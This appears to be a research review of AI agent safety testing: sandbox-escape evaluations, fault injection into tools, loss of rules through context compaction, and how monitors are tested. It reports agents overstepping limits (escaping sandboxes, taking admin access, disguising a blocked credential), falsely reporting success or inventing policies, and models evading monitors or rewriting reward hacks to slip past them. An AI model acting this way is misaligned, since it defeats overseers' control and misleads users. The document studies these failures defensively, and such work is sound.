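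Even the newer models depended heavily on the few sentences that told them the rules. They reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios without those sentences and in about 2% or less with them. These models seem quite willing to respect a boundary but not very good at inferring that one exists. Because a description of the sandbox looks like background information, an editor trying to shorten the prompt could easily cut it.

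The opposite mistake is to leave in a line that encourages an agent to go too far. When Anthropic varied the wording of its tasks, removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by at most 6 points. But for five of the six models, the rate fell by 23 to 26 points when Anthropic removed wording that gave the agent wide control of its computer or asked for an exhaustive search and an account of everything it had looked at. Such wording can easily appear in an ordinary prompt. For example, a manager at the shop might tell the agent that it has full control of its workspace, meaning only that it doesn't need to ask before saving a file.

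Because wording matters, the baseline rates also depend on Anthropic's prompts as well as on the models. With less permissive prompts, Siren would have found models reaching outside the sandbox much less often, and its added rules would have had less to prevent.

Siren cannot support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules "do more than any wall", because Anthropic had weakened every sandbox barrier in it. 杨 reports that Anthropic itself is more careful, saying these measures are no substitute for configuring a sandbox correctly and fixing its weaknesses. Anthropic's account of its products similarly distinguishes prompts and classifiers, which affect what an agent tends to do, from a sandbox, which limits what it can do.

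In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like a routine request. The agent sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, the model did not detect anything improper, and a classifier would not have either. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's file and network access would have prevented this. Written rules had a large effect in Siren, but nobody was attacking the agent there, and its user had not asked it to break a rule. That effect may not persist if either condition changes.

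Still, a team can build a strong sandbox and also describe it to the model. An early version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran the model inside a virtual machine without telling it that it was in a sandbox. That was reasonable if the sandbox was strong, but Siren suggests it gave up a second layer of protection that would have been easy to add. The description has to be true, however, unlike the claim in Anthropic's hacking exercises that there was no internet access.

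### Did the newer models suspect a test?

A credential lying just outside a broken sandbox may look planted. If the newer models recognized the test and behaved better because of it, their low misuse rates would partly measure how well they spot tests. O’Rahilly and Kaviani examine evaluation awareness as part of Siren's results. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), a commentary by a pseudonymous writer, relays a caution from Anthropic that the newer models may have held back partly because they suspected a test.

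Some arithmetic helps to show how much it could account for. Assume the worst case, in which a model that suspects a test never misbehaves. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of scenarios and its measured misuse rate is *r*, then its rate when it suspects nothing is:

unsuspecting rate = *r* / (1 − *a*)

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a different Anthropic test, an automated audit of behavior, in which 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts showed signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. If the share in Siren were also 43%, a measured misuse rate of 1.6% would hide an unsuspecting rate of 2.8%. That would be worse, but still about a ninth of Mythos 5's measured rate. For suspicion alone to hide a rate as high as Mythos 5's 25.8%, Mythos 5.2 would have to suspect a test in about 94% of scenarios.

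That is possible. Siren's bait may be more conspicuous than anything in the audit, and the audit counted only cases where awareness affected a choice, so a looser count would give a higher share. But a comparison between two other models suggests that awareness is not the main explanation. Their shares in the audit were 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, yet in Siren, Mythos 5.1 misused outside material at least eight times as often as Opus 5.5. Unless the two models differ much more in how often they recognize Siren than they did in the audit, something else must have made Opus 5.5 more restrained.

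As cheema points out, Anthropic's release documents for Mythos 5.2 give little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes its behavior. For Siren, the most useful figure would be each model's misuse rate in runs with no sign of suspicion, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Some of the 68% to 96% reduction attributed to the added rules could also come from awareness, because a prompt that names the sandbox and lists what the agent must not do might look like part of a test.

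### Why the rates do not carry over to ordinary use

Anthropic built all six models and the scenarios meant to tempt them. It decided how weak to make each sandbox, what to leave outside and which uses to count as misaligned. This does not make the results wrong, and Anthropic published some unflattering ones. But an outside group might have chosen different temptations, and Siren's results do not show how other companies' models would compare. Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before deploying them and uses the results to decide what to fix. This is sensible, but future models may therefore improve on Siren faster than they improve elsewhere.

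Recorded rates of misuse are much lower in real work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the company's internal use caught the model working around safeguards, or starting helper agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In Siren the same model had a misuse rate of 12.7%, more than a thousand times higher. Much of that gap comes from Anthropic counting by completion. A completion is one response from the model, and a long task can take hundreds, so a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean a few percent of such tasks. The rate also leaves out anything the monitoring missed. But the largest reason for the gap is probably that most real tasks contain no broken sandbox and no bait. The behavior does still occur outside Siren. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it use a weakness in a sandbox to read files beyond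 its environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

Siren estimates how likely an agent is to misbehave once it has an opportunity. To estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use, a company would also need to know how common the opportunities are. Suppose that one task in 1,000 runs in a sandbox with a gap the agent can find and something useful on the other side. An agent with a misuse rate of 1% would misuse something in one task out of 100,000, or about ten times a day at a company running a million tasks daily. The 1% comes from Siren, but the one in 1,000 is invented, and a company that has not found the gaps in its own sandboxes has no good way to estimate the real figure.

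## Experiments that break an agent's tools and messages

Siren tempted agents with something useful just outside a weakened sandbox. Other researchers leave the sandbox alone and break what the agent uses inside it: its tools, the messages it gets from other agents, and its record of its own instructions. Several call this chaos engineering. This work has produced good evidence about which faults make agents fail at their tasks, but much less about which faults make them behave badly.

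### Following one call through an injector

A fault injector is software that sits between an agent and something the agent relies on. It lets most traffic through and changes, delays or withholds the rest, while the agent's own prompt and code stay the same. Iannillo (2025), in *ChaosLLM*, wrapped a thin layer of this kind around each tool. One test task asked an agent to add a 15% tip to a $120 restaurant bill and split it four ways. With a small error injected, the exchange goes roughly like this:

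1. The model writes a call to its calculator tool: 120 × 1.15 ÷ 4.
2. The injector intercepts the call and checks its settings, which specify a small numerical error for this tool.
3. It forwards the call to the real calculator, which returns 34.5.
4. It shifts the result by a random amount, say to 35.1, and hands it to the agent in the usual format.
5. The agent decides it needs no more tools and tells the user that each person owes $35.10.

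Nothing in the exchange looks like an error.

AgentChaos, built by Gou Tan and colleagues (2026), instead sits between the agent's software and the model, and makes the model's own replies arrive late, cut short or garbled. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put an injector between agents that divide a task. Their clean runs passed through the same injector with its faults turned off, so the injector's presence could not explain a difference between clean and faulty runs. Netflix gave both of its groups fresh copies of a service for the same reason.

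Zhou and colleagues also checked that each fault reached its target. Of 16,200 planned faults, 318 never did because the run ended first, and they excluded those runs. Iannillo's results show why this check matters. When a tool hung and never replied, agents still gave the right answer in 15 of 45 runs, but they hadn't called the broken tool in any of those 15. Those runs are evidence that the agents could do without the tool, but not that they could recover from a hang.

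### Faults that look like normal replies do the most damage

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested agents on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with tools that sometimes timed out, returned partial data or refused a call because of too many requests (a rate limit). The four studies compare as follows:

| Study | What it breaks | Size | Most damaging fault | What counts as success |
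|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Tool replies | 1,280 runs, 2 models | Rate limits | The right final state |
| Iannillo | Tool replies | 225 runs, 3 models | Hangs | The right answer |
| AgentChaos | Model replies | 65 fault configurations, 5 agent systems, 4 models | Truncated replies | A correct solution |
| Zhou and colleagues | Messages between agents | Over 29,000 runs, 3 models | Messages with parts missing | The right result, sometimes with supporting evidence |

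In Iannillo's runs, hangs caused the most failures, but these were obvious because nearly all ended in a timeout. Small errors led to confident wrong answers in 24 of 45 runs, according to the results table (the text gives 26). Obviously garbled replies did so in only 7 of 45, because agents usually noticed the garbling and worked out the answer themselves.

The larger studies also found that agents coped better with outright failures than with incomplete or bad data. In AgentChaos, a truncated reply did more harm than a server error, which agents detected and retried. Accuracy in diagnosing truncation afterwards was only 4.3%. Zhou and colleagues found that messages with parts missing led to failure 85.5% of the time, compared with 73.4% for timeouts. Of the failures caused by missing parts, 76.2% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. *AgentCheck* (2026), which tested five agent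 setups on 12 kinds of fault, reports average scores of about 9.2 out of 10 when tools failed outright and 4.8 when they returned bad data.

The differences that make Gupta's result look like an exception could easily be chance, because they rest on very few failures. Of the 80 runs for each fault type, 5 failed with rate limits, 2 with partial data and 1 with timeouts.

Slow replies did no harm in Iannillo's short tasks, where every agent waited. They can matter more in long tasks. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed a single message by one second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. Runs took 59 seconds longer on average, though the median increase was only 6.6 seconds. A few very long runs must have raised the average, and some of those may have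 been long for reasons unrelated to the delay.

### Extra agents help only if they can replace each other

Gupta compared ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and acting, with Reflexion agents, which also review their own failures before trying again. The simpler ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%), and the Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67.3%). A gap that size would arise by chance about one time in eight, so it is weak evidence that self-review hinders recovery. The counts cover only explicit errors such as timeouts, which are the easiest faults to notice.

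AgentChaos found a much larger difference between designs. On one set of programming problems, faults lowered the success rate of a pipeline called MapCoder by about 49 percentage points, compared with 18 to 24 for three other multi-agent systems. In a pipeline, each step builds on the last, so one bad reply can spoil everything after it. MapCoder ranked last with all four models in the paper's results, but the order of the other three systems varied by model. Tan and colleagues nonetheless describe the ranking as identical across models.

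Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness in chains of agents. Under faults, two designs that passed evidence along a single route succeeded in about 3% of runs. A third design, which also sent the evidence directly to the agent making the decision, succeeded in 53%. Nearly all of this advantage came from faults in the last handoff, which the direct route bypassed, so the gain is partly built into the experiment, but it is still informative. On matched runs, switching to this design rescued 19% to 27% of failures, compared with at most 4.5% for switching models.

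Complexity can also help a system survive faults when designers add it for that purpose. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) built a system in which agents check each other's work and a separate agent replaces any that fail. When the researchers combined three kinds of fault, the system's accuracy on one set of software tasks fell from 75% to 66%. A single agent's accuracy fell from 66% to 4%, and that of MetaGPT, an established multi-agent system, fell from 71% to zero. The researchers chose faults that their system was designed to survive, so it may do worse on others. Still, the studies are fairly consistent in that another agent makes a system more fragile if the task cannot succeed without it, and sturdier if it offers another way to succeed, as the database did for Netflix's cache.

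### What a success score leaves out

These four studies mainly measured whether the agent finished its task. Iannillo also counted confident wrong answers, and Zhou and colleagues sometimes required evidence for a result, which comes closer to measuring honesty. None of the studies counted unauthorized actions.

This is a serious gap for anyone looking for hidden safety dependencies. Suppose the shop's order lookup fails while a customer is waiting for a refund. One agent says it can't see the order and passes the case to staff. Another guesses the price from the customer's email and pays the refund. If the guess is right, the shop's database ends up correct, so a test of task success would pass the second agent and fail the first, and a team using that test to choose between them would pick the agent that guessed.

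Gupta's published check for a travel task has this weakness. It verifies that the right flight has a confirmed reservation in the right passenger's name. As written, it would also pass an agent that mistakenly booked a second flight after a timeout.

Task success can hide a loss of safety. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* reports that flipping random bits in a model's computation barely changed, on average, how often prompt injection attacks succeeded. The researchers then took one fault that had let an attack succeed and applied it to the whole test set. The success rate of attacks on that model, Qwen3.6-27B, rose from 31% to 43%, and in tasks involving the messaging service Slack it rose from 57% to 92%. The share of tasks completed also rose slightly, from 56% to 58%, so a team monitoring only task completion and the average attack success rate across faults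 would have missed the problem.

*SSCBench* (2026) raises a related problem with interpreting faults. Two runs can have the same fault and the same bad outcome, even though one agent ignored correct information that later contradicted the faulty reply and the other never saw any. To tell whether an agent was careless or just misinformed, testers have to record what it could have known when it acted.

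### What agents report after a tool fails

Some recent studies do score honesty. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) asked a model for facts that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made sure the tool never supplied them. The right response was to say that the information was unavailable. In the main test, on 688 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a dishonest reply 14.1% of the time. In those replies, it usually presented a value it had no basis for and occasionally blamed a policy that did not exist.

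The model's honesty depended mostly on whether the tool's reply carried an error status. When it did, the model was never dishonest. When the status was "ok", the rate of dishonesty was 45.3% for blacked-out values, 23.3% for corrupted values and 18.6% for out-of-date ones. Somebody probably added the status field to help programmers find bugs. A developer who changed a tool to return "ok" with an empty result, perhaps to reduce error alerts, could make the agent less honest without changing the model or its prompt.

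An agent may claim success even when it sees an error message. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the failure was visible in all 100 tasks, yet 22.8% of replies from six models claimed a success the model had not achieved. The likely reason is pressure from the user. For the first three models tested, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the rate was near zero with neutral requests and 85% when the user insisted on a choice the agent had no evidence for. Each kind of request came with different tasks, so the pressure may not explain the whole difference. Still, an agent that reports failures honestly in tests with neutral requests may not do so when a user pressures it.

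Both groups found a simple remedy. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to state whether retrieval had worked before it answered, and dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Zhu and colleagues required a short report with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action, which cut false claims of success from 22.8% to 0.8%. A plain instruction to be open about failures cut them only to 9.3%. Models may misreport partly because their prompts give them no standard way to say that a step failed. Sethi and colleagues examined nine widely used agent frameworks and found no prompts that told the model what to do when a step failed. Zhu and colleagues did not test their report format when tools work, so it could also make agents report failures that never happened.

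Safety instructions can make a broken tool harder to spot. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models tools that returned empty or malformed data with a success code. The models presented the bad data as a genuine result in 56.6% of valid runs, although this count includes fairly mild cases, such as telling a user that no profile data was available. They blamed a privacy rule in only 1 of 396 runs. After Singh added a standard instruction to protect privacy and data security, they blamed a privacy rule in 15 of 380 runs, even though no rule forbade the request.

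That is a small share, but it could mislead anyone running an ablation. A tester who removed the privacy line would see fewer refusals and might conclude that the line had been protecting customers' data, even though the tool had returned no usable data in these runs.

### Rules that disappear when the context is shortened

An agent can also lose its instructions through compaction, a normal part of how harnesses handle long tasks. Compaction replaced Summer Yue's instruction with a summary that left it out. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do after compaction, counting only unauthorized actions that took effect, such as deleting messages or publishing after an order to stop. They independently varied the pressure to finish, whether the agent's summary still contained the rules, and whether a forbidden action was available. Every task also had a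 permitted way to finish.

In the main experiment, with 1,200 runs on five models, agents took unauthorized actions 55% of the time when the rules were missing and a forbidden action was available. Neither condition had much effect alone. Missing rules alone have no effect by definition, because an agent cannot take a forbidden action that isn't available. A test environment therefore has to include a forbidden action, or deleting the agent's rules will appear to make no difference.

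In ten other kinds of work, agents broke the rules 62% of the time when the rules were missing and never did after the researchers restored them. In a separate comparison, agents broke the rules 87% of the time when given a summary that omitted them, but never when the summary kept them, which confirmed that summarizing itself was not the problem.

Ying and colleagues left the rules out deliberately, so their figures do not measure how often this happens by accident. Other studies suggest that accidental loss is common. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of safety rules after one round of compaction and 10% after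 five, despite being prompted to keep them.

Task scores can easily miss this. In the first of those two studies, compacting far more often did not measurably change the scores of the two models with the largest context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Agents could recover most of what they needed by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

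Whether an agent follows its rules after compaction can also depend on which model writes the summary. In Chen's main experiment, compaction alone never led GLM-5.1 to break a rule. Chen then had different models write the summaries, using only company-specific rules. GLM-5.1 broke a rule in 1 of 15 runs (7%) when it worked from its own summaries, and in 8 of 15 (53%) when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek's model. The samples are small, but the difference is unlikely to be chance. GLM-5.1's unusual obedience in the main experiment had depended largely on its skill at writing summaries. A company that switched to a cheaper model for summaries could lose that protection without changing the agent.

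Chen's remedy was to keep the rules out of the summary and reinsert them after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations to zero for all seven models. It may work less well elsewhere, since repeating the instruction in the recreation of Yue's inbox prevented only some of the unauthorized deletions.

### Staying within bounds can depend on working tools

An agent could finish all of Ying and colleagues' tasks without breaking a rule, but the agents in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident often had to break one to finish. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that they had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. This behavior was "particularly prevalent" when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or not working properly.

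One agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but its interface had no control for doing so. It searched its environment, gained administrator access and used it to change the time. The training system scored the task as a success and rewarded the agent. The problem with success scores is worse here because a score used in training also shapes the model's later behavior. An agent with broken tools may be able to earn its reward only by taking unauthorized actions, so this kind of training can produce a model that behaves well until something it needs stops working.

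If so, an ordinary tool can be a safeguard. Suppose the shop's agent can also issue store credit, which has no confirmation line and no limit. If the refund tool goes down, the agent might start using store credit for refunds, even if it never did while the tool worked. The shop would then have lost a protection that its engineers think of only as a payment service. They would probably record the outage as a reliability problem and look for failed refunds, not improper credits.

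The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. OpenAI describes the pattern but doesn't give separate rates for working and broken tools, so nobody can calculate a dependency from its account. The model behind most of the incident was also a research prototype, and other models may behave differently. Siren offers some indirect support, since agents were less likely to reach outside their sandbox when they had a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox.

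A direct test would give agents the same tasks with working and broken tools, leave a forbidden route open inside a safe outer sandbox, and compare how often agents take it. None of the studies above makes that comparison. Those that break tools mostly count finished tasks or honest replies. Ying and colleagues count unauthorized actions, but they always leave the agent a permitted way to finish.

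## Routine testing of classifiers and monitors, and its model in industry

When the shop's refund monitor raises no alerts for a week, either there were no suspicious refunds or the monitor has stopped working. A safety classifier has the same problem, since it lets every reply through both when it is broken and when there is nothing to block. If the order lookup breaks, by contrast, customers soon complain. Chemical plants have a similar problem with valves that should close only in an emergency, because a valve can be stuck for years before anyone needs it. Their engineers test such devices on a schedule and use a simple formula to decide how often.

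### A classifier that fails open fails silently

If the shop's safety classifier crashes and the product fails open, replies go out unscored and nobody notices. Failing closed would lose the shop some sales, but it would soon learn of the fault, because customers would stop getting replies and start complaining within minutes.

That only helps if the product detects the fault. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a case in which nothing had crashed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no record of these conversations reached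 any reviewer. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A rule to fail closed on errors would not have helped, because the software was working as configured.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately asked for harmful material. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 transcripts from the exercises, and found no clear misuse. The exercise transcripts show that the search could find the kind of material it was looking for. Comparing the 378 it found with a full list of such exercises would also give a hit rate.

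The company concluded that it was now more likely to have other unknown problems of this kind. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. A check requiring much less work would probably have found the fault on the first day. The company could have sent one message that the classifier should block by every route into the model and seen whether the model answered.

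### How often to test a safety device

A proof test is a periodic check for faults that would otherwise stay hidden until an emergency. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* explains that IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in industries such as chemicals, requires companies to base the frequency of these tests on a calculation. They calculate the average probability that a safety device will not work when needed. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, define this as the probability that the device is in a failed state, averaged over the time between tests.

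Suppose hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ, engineers test the device every T years, and each test finds any fault so that they can fix it. The best interval follows in four steps:

1. At a time s after the last test, the probability that the device has failed is 1 − e^(−λs), which is close to λs when λs is small.
2. This probability climbs from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is λT/2. The same expression appears in HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator.
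3. If each test takes the device offline for a time t while the plant keeps running, the plant is also unprotected for a share t/T of the time. The total is U = λT/2 + t/T.
4. Testing more often shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, λ/2 − t/T², equals zero, which gives T = √(2t/λ).

If a device develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average (λ = 0.1 a year) and each test takes it offline for four hours (0.000457 years), the best test interval is √(2 × 0.000457 / 0.1) = 0.0956 years, or about 35 days.

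| Time between tests | Unavailable through hidden faults | Unavailable through testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.10% | 2.38% | 2.5% |
| 35 days | 0.48% | 0.48% | 0.96% |
| 90 days | 1.23% | 0.19% | 1.4% |
| 1 year | 5.00% | 0.05% | 5.0% |

Even at the best test interval, the device is unavailable for about 84 hours a year, half of them because of the tests. Weekly testing leaves the plant unprotected for more than twice as long. The interval only needs to be roughly right, since testing every 90 days instead of every 35 adds less than half a percentage point to the share of time the device is unavailable.

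A plant can avoid the risk during a test by shutting down, but then it loses production. According to Risknowlogy, every operator ends up having to choose between interrupting the process, which loses money, and carrying on without knowing whether the safety function still works. The shop could pause its refund agent while it tests the classifier, but the t/T term would then measure lost business instead of unprotected customers.

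### Assumptions that an AI monitor breaks

The formula assumes a constant rate of failure, which is reasonable for a valve that slowly corrodes. But an AI monitor is most likely to fail when somebody changes something such as the model it watches, the filters on its alerts or the kind of work agents do. The fault on Anthropic's feedback platforms was there from the start. If the shop tested every 35 days and replaced its model on day two, a resulting fault could go unnoticed for about a month, so the shop should test after every change as well as on schedule.

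The formula also treats a device as either working or broken. A monitor can catch nearly all of one kind of misbehavior and none of another, and its detection can gradually get worse as traffic changes. A monitor therefore needs a separate detection rate for each kind of misbehavior.

A third assumption is that every test finds every fault. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, relax it. If routine tests find only a share c of the faults, and the rest stay hidden until a complete overhaul every T₂ years, average unavailability becomes

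cλT/2 + (1 − c)λT₂/2

With λ = 0.1, tests every 35 days that find 90% of faults, and an overhaul every two years, the first term is 0.43% and the second is 1.0%. The 10% of faults that the tests miss therefore contribute more than twice as much as the 90% they find. The problem is worse for an AI monitor, because nobody knows c and no overhaul finds every fault. Tests built from known attacks give little evidence of whether the monitor will catch unknown ones.

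Finally, HSE restricts the formula to devices that are needed no more than once a year and no more than twice between tests. The shop in the earlier example, with five planted instructions a month, faces about 60 attacks a year, far above that limit. If its classifier were unavailable 0.96% of the time and attacks came at random, about 0.6 attacks a year would arrive while it was down. A broken valve does not make the pressure in a pipe rise, but an attacker, or an agent that keeps trying until something works, may get through while the classifier is down much more often than chance would suggest.

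### Planting faults for a monitor to catch

Testers can leave a monitor running and give it something to detect. The monitor then spends no time offline for testing, so they can test it as often as they like. With daily tests, the device in the example would be unavailable because of hidden faults only about 0.014% of the time, provided the tests found every fault.

The idea predates AI monitors by several decades. Operators of SAGE, an American air defense system, spent eight-hour shifts watching radar screens for unidentified aircraft, which very rarely appeared. The system added artificial aircraft to the screens. Tests showed that operators needed some artificial aircraft to stay alert, and the share each operator spotted gave a running estimate of that person's performance. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial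 inspectors by the psychologist Donald Broadbent.

Around 1970 the programmer Gerald Weinberg described the same method for software, now known as error seeding. Someone secretly adds bugs to a program and counts how many the testers find. If they find 15 of 20 planted bugs and 30 real ones, they are catching about 75%, so the program probably started with about 40 real bugs and still has about 10. The estimate depends on real bugs being as easy to find as planted ones. Weinberg admitted that nobody could imitate a bug as well as SAGE could imitate an aircraft.

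Airports use the method every day. In threat image projection, software inserts a prerecorded picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Many airports use the results to measure how well screeners detect threats, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. Real bombs are so rare that screeners drift toward passing every bag. The inserted pictures make threats appear more often and give screeners feedback on their performance.

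The measurements can detect small changes. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center for aviation security, describes a study of checkpoint screeners that used these data. When workload was high, the share of prohibited items that screeners caught had dropped by 2% after ten minutes, and it then fell faster as the shift went on. Researchers could not have measured this decline from real bombs alone. The study is not evidence that projection itself makes screeners better, because every screener in it saw projected threats. The SAGE tests are more direct evidence about alertness, but Weinberg gave no figures for them.

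Planted threats have to resemble real ones. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of representative items and pooling results, because a few images are not enough to judge one screener. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images also look artificial, which may weaken the test. Similarly, if a planted transcript reads like a test, an AI monitor may flag it more readily than it would flag a real agent doing the same thing.

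At the shop, an engineer could add a few made-up improper refunds to the records the monitor reads each day, without sending them to the payment system. The test should pass only if a member of staff receives the alert, because a monitor can score a refund correctly and still email someone who no longer works there.

### How Anthropic tests the monitors on its own agents

AI companies use monitors to review what their agents do inside the company. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes an arrangement in which AI monitors read transcripts of the agents' work and flag suspicious activity for people to judge. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives detection rates for two versions of its main monitor, an older one that gave a verdict immediately and a newer one that reasons first.

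| What the monitor read | Older version flagged | Newer version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attack strategies by a tester from METR | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| That tester's best strategy | about 0% | about 0% |
| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior | 92% | 100% |
| Real transcripts of reckless or insecure behavior | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| MonitorBench Hard, a test set for monitors | 90% | 87% |
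| The same set inside much longer transcripts | 5% | 32% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

No single number can summarize the newer monitor's performance, because it caught everything in tests with invented transcripts and nothing in tests with the METR tester's best strategy. Anthropic notes that the very long transcripts are a harsher test than real use, because in practice the monitor runs many times over the course of a transcript. The newer version's gain against METR's strategies may partly reflect that the tester had mostly practiced against the older one.

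Anthropic responds that its models are unlikely to know about the strategy that always works. When staff asked Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, to guess the most important weaknesses in the monitoring, the model did not mention the ones Anthropic was worried about. The company acknowledges that its defenses rely "to a significant extent on security by obscurity". That may be good enough for now, but it means the monitor's detection rate depends on what future models learn.

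A second stage discards 95% of this monitor's flags, and a summarizing tool picks about 30 cases a week for a researcher to review. To test this filtering, Anthropic mixed five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into a day of real traffic, much as an airport adds a fictional bomb to a queue of bags. The filtering kept four of the five. With only five transcripts, the true share of attacks it keeps could be anywhere from below a third to nearly 100%.

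The second stage can discard real cases that the first stage flagged. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrates on the most serious kinds of risk. If the first stage catches 87% of cases and the second passes on 80% of those, people see only about 70%. Anthropic also adjusted the second stage's filters regularly without checking how many real cases the new filters discarded. And since the tool aims to surface roughly the same number of cases each week, a drop in detection might leave the researcher's list the same length but fill it with less serious cases.

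Anthropic ran a harder test on the part of its training-monitoring system that looks for reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor caught about 90% of the hacks often enough to raise a serious alarm. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite detected hacks so that the monitor would be less likely to catch them. No hack fell below the alarm threshold after a single attempt. With up to ten rounds of attempts, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model got about 40% of them below it. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against the monitor, but a fixed library of planted faults would have missed the weakness.

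An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the same monitoring and its evaluations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the report itself, so their review did not independently check the detection rates. The METR tester's three weeks of attacks in the spring came much closer to an independent check.

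### OpenAI's replay of past misbehavior

Realistic test cases can also come from situations where an agent has already misbehaved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on a problem for very long periods. It kept trying when it hit barriers that usually made earlier models give up. It once spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post its results on a public site. On another task, a scanner blocked a credential, so the model disguised the credential and carried on.

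OpenAI paused access to the model, improved its training, and built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then tested the model with the new safeguards in a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity.

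The post gives no counts, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. "Low severity" also seems to depend partly on luck, because one of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, and it did nothing only because it timed out. OpenAI had also used the observed failures to develop its new evaluations, so the replayed cases may have been easier for the new safeguards than fresh ones would be.

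A replay does not repeat the original events exactly because, according to OpenAI, models behave somewhat randomly and a reconstructed environment is never a perfect copy. The model may not misbehave at all in a replay, which leaves the monitor nothing to catch. If the model misbehaves in 40 of 100 replays and the monitor catches 34 of those, its detection rate is 34 out of 40, or 85%. A tester who counted the 6 misses against all 100 replays might report 94%, wrongly treating the 60 replays without misbehavior as successful detections.

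Running a monitor over saved transcripts avoids this because the input is the same each time. OpenAI later did that with its records of the Hugging Face attack. But a saved transcript, like the auto mode replays, cannot show what the agent would have done next, so testers learn more from using both methods.

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring limited access to the model several weeks earlier. The same day, it linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The report concerned a different deployment from the attack, but the coincidence shows that a clean record from one monitor is little evidence of safety in places the monitor does not cover.

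### What an agent does when it thinks nobody is watching

A monitor that never raises an alert could still prevent a lot of harm if the agent behaves better because it expects someone to notice misbehavior. Detection rates cannot measure this effect, and the harm would begin when the agent learned that the monitor was gone.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the prospect of review can change what a model does. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, still in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where no one had mentioned a reviewer. Some of its training tasks did include one, and the habit had spread. Anthropic rolled back three days of training to remove it. The model was apparently writing for an imagined reader, which suggests that the effect may persist for a while when nobody is there.

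Other models have tried to bypass monitoring. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, and in simulations the model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. OpenAI's long-running model also worked around a scanner, but it told the user what it was doing.

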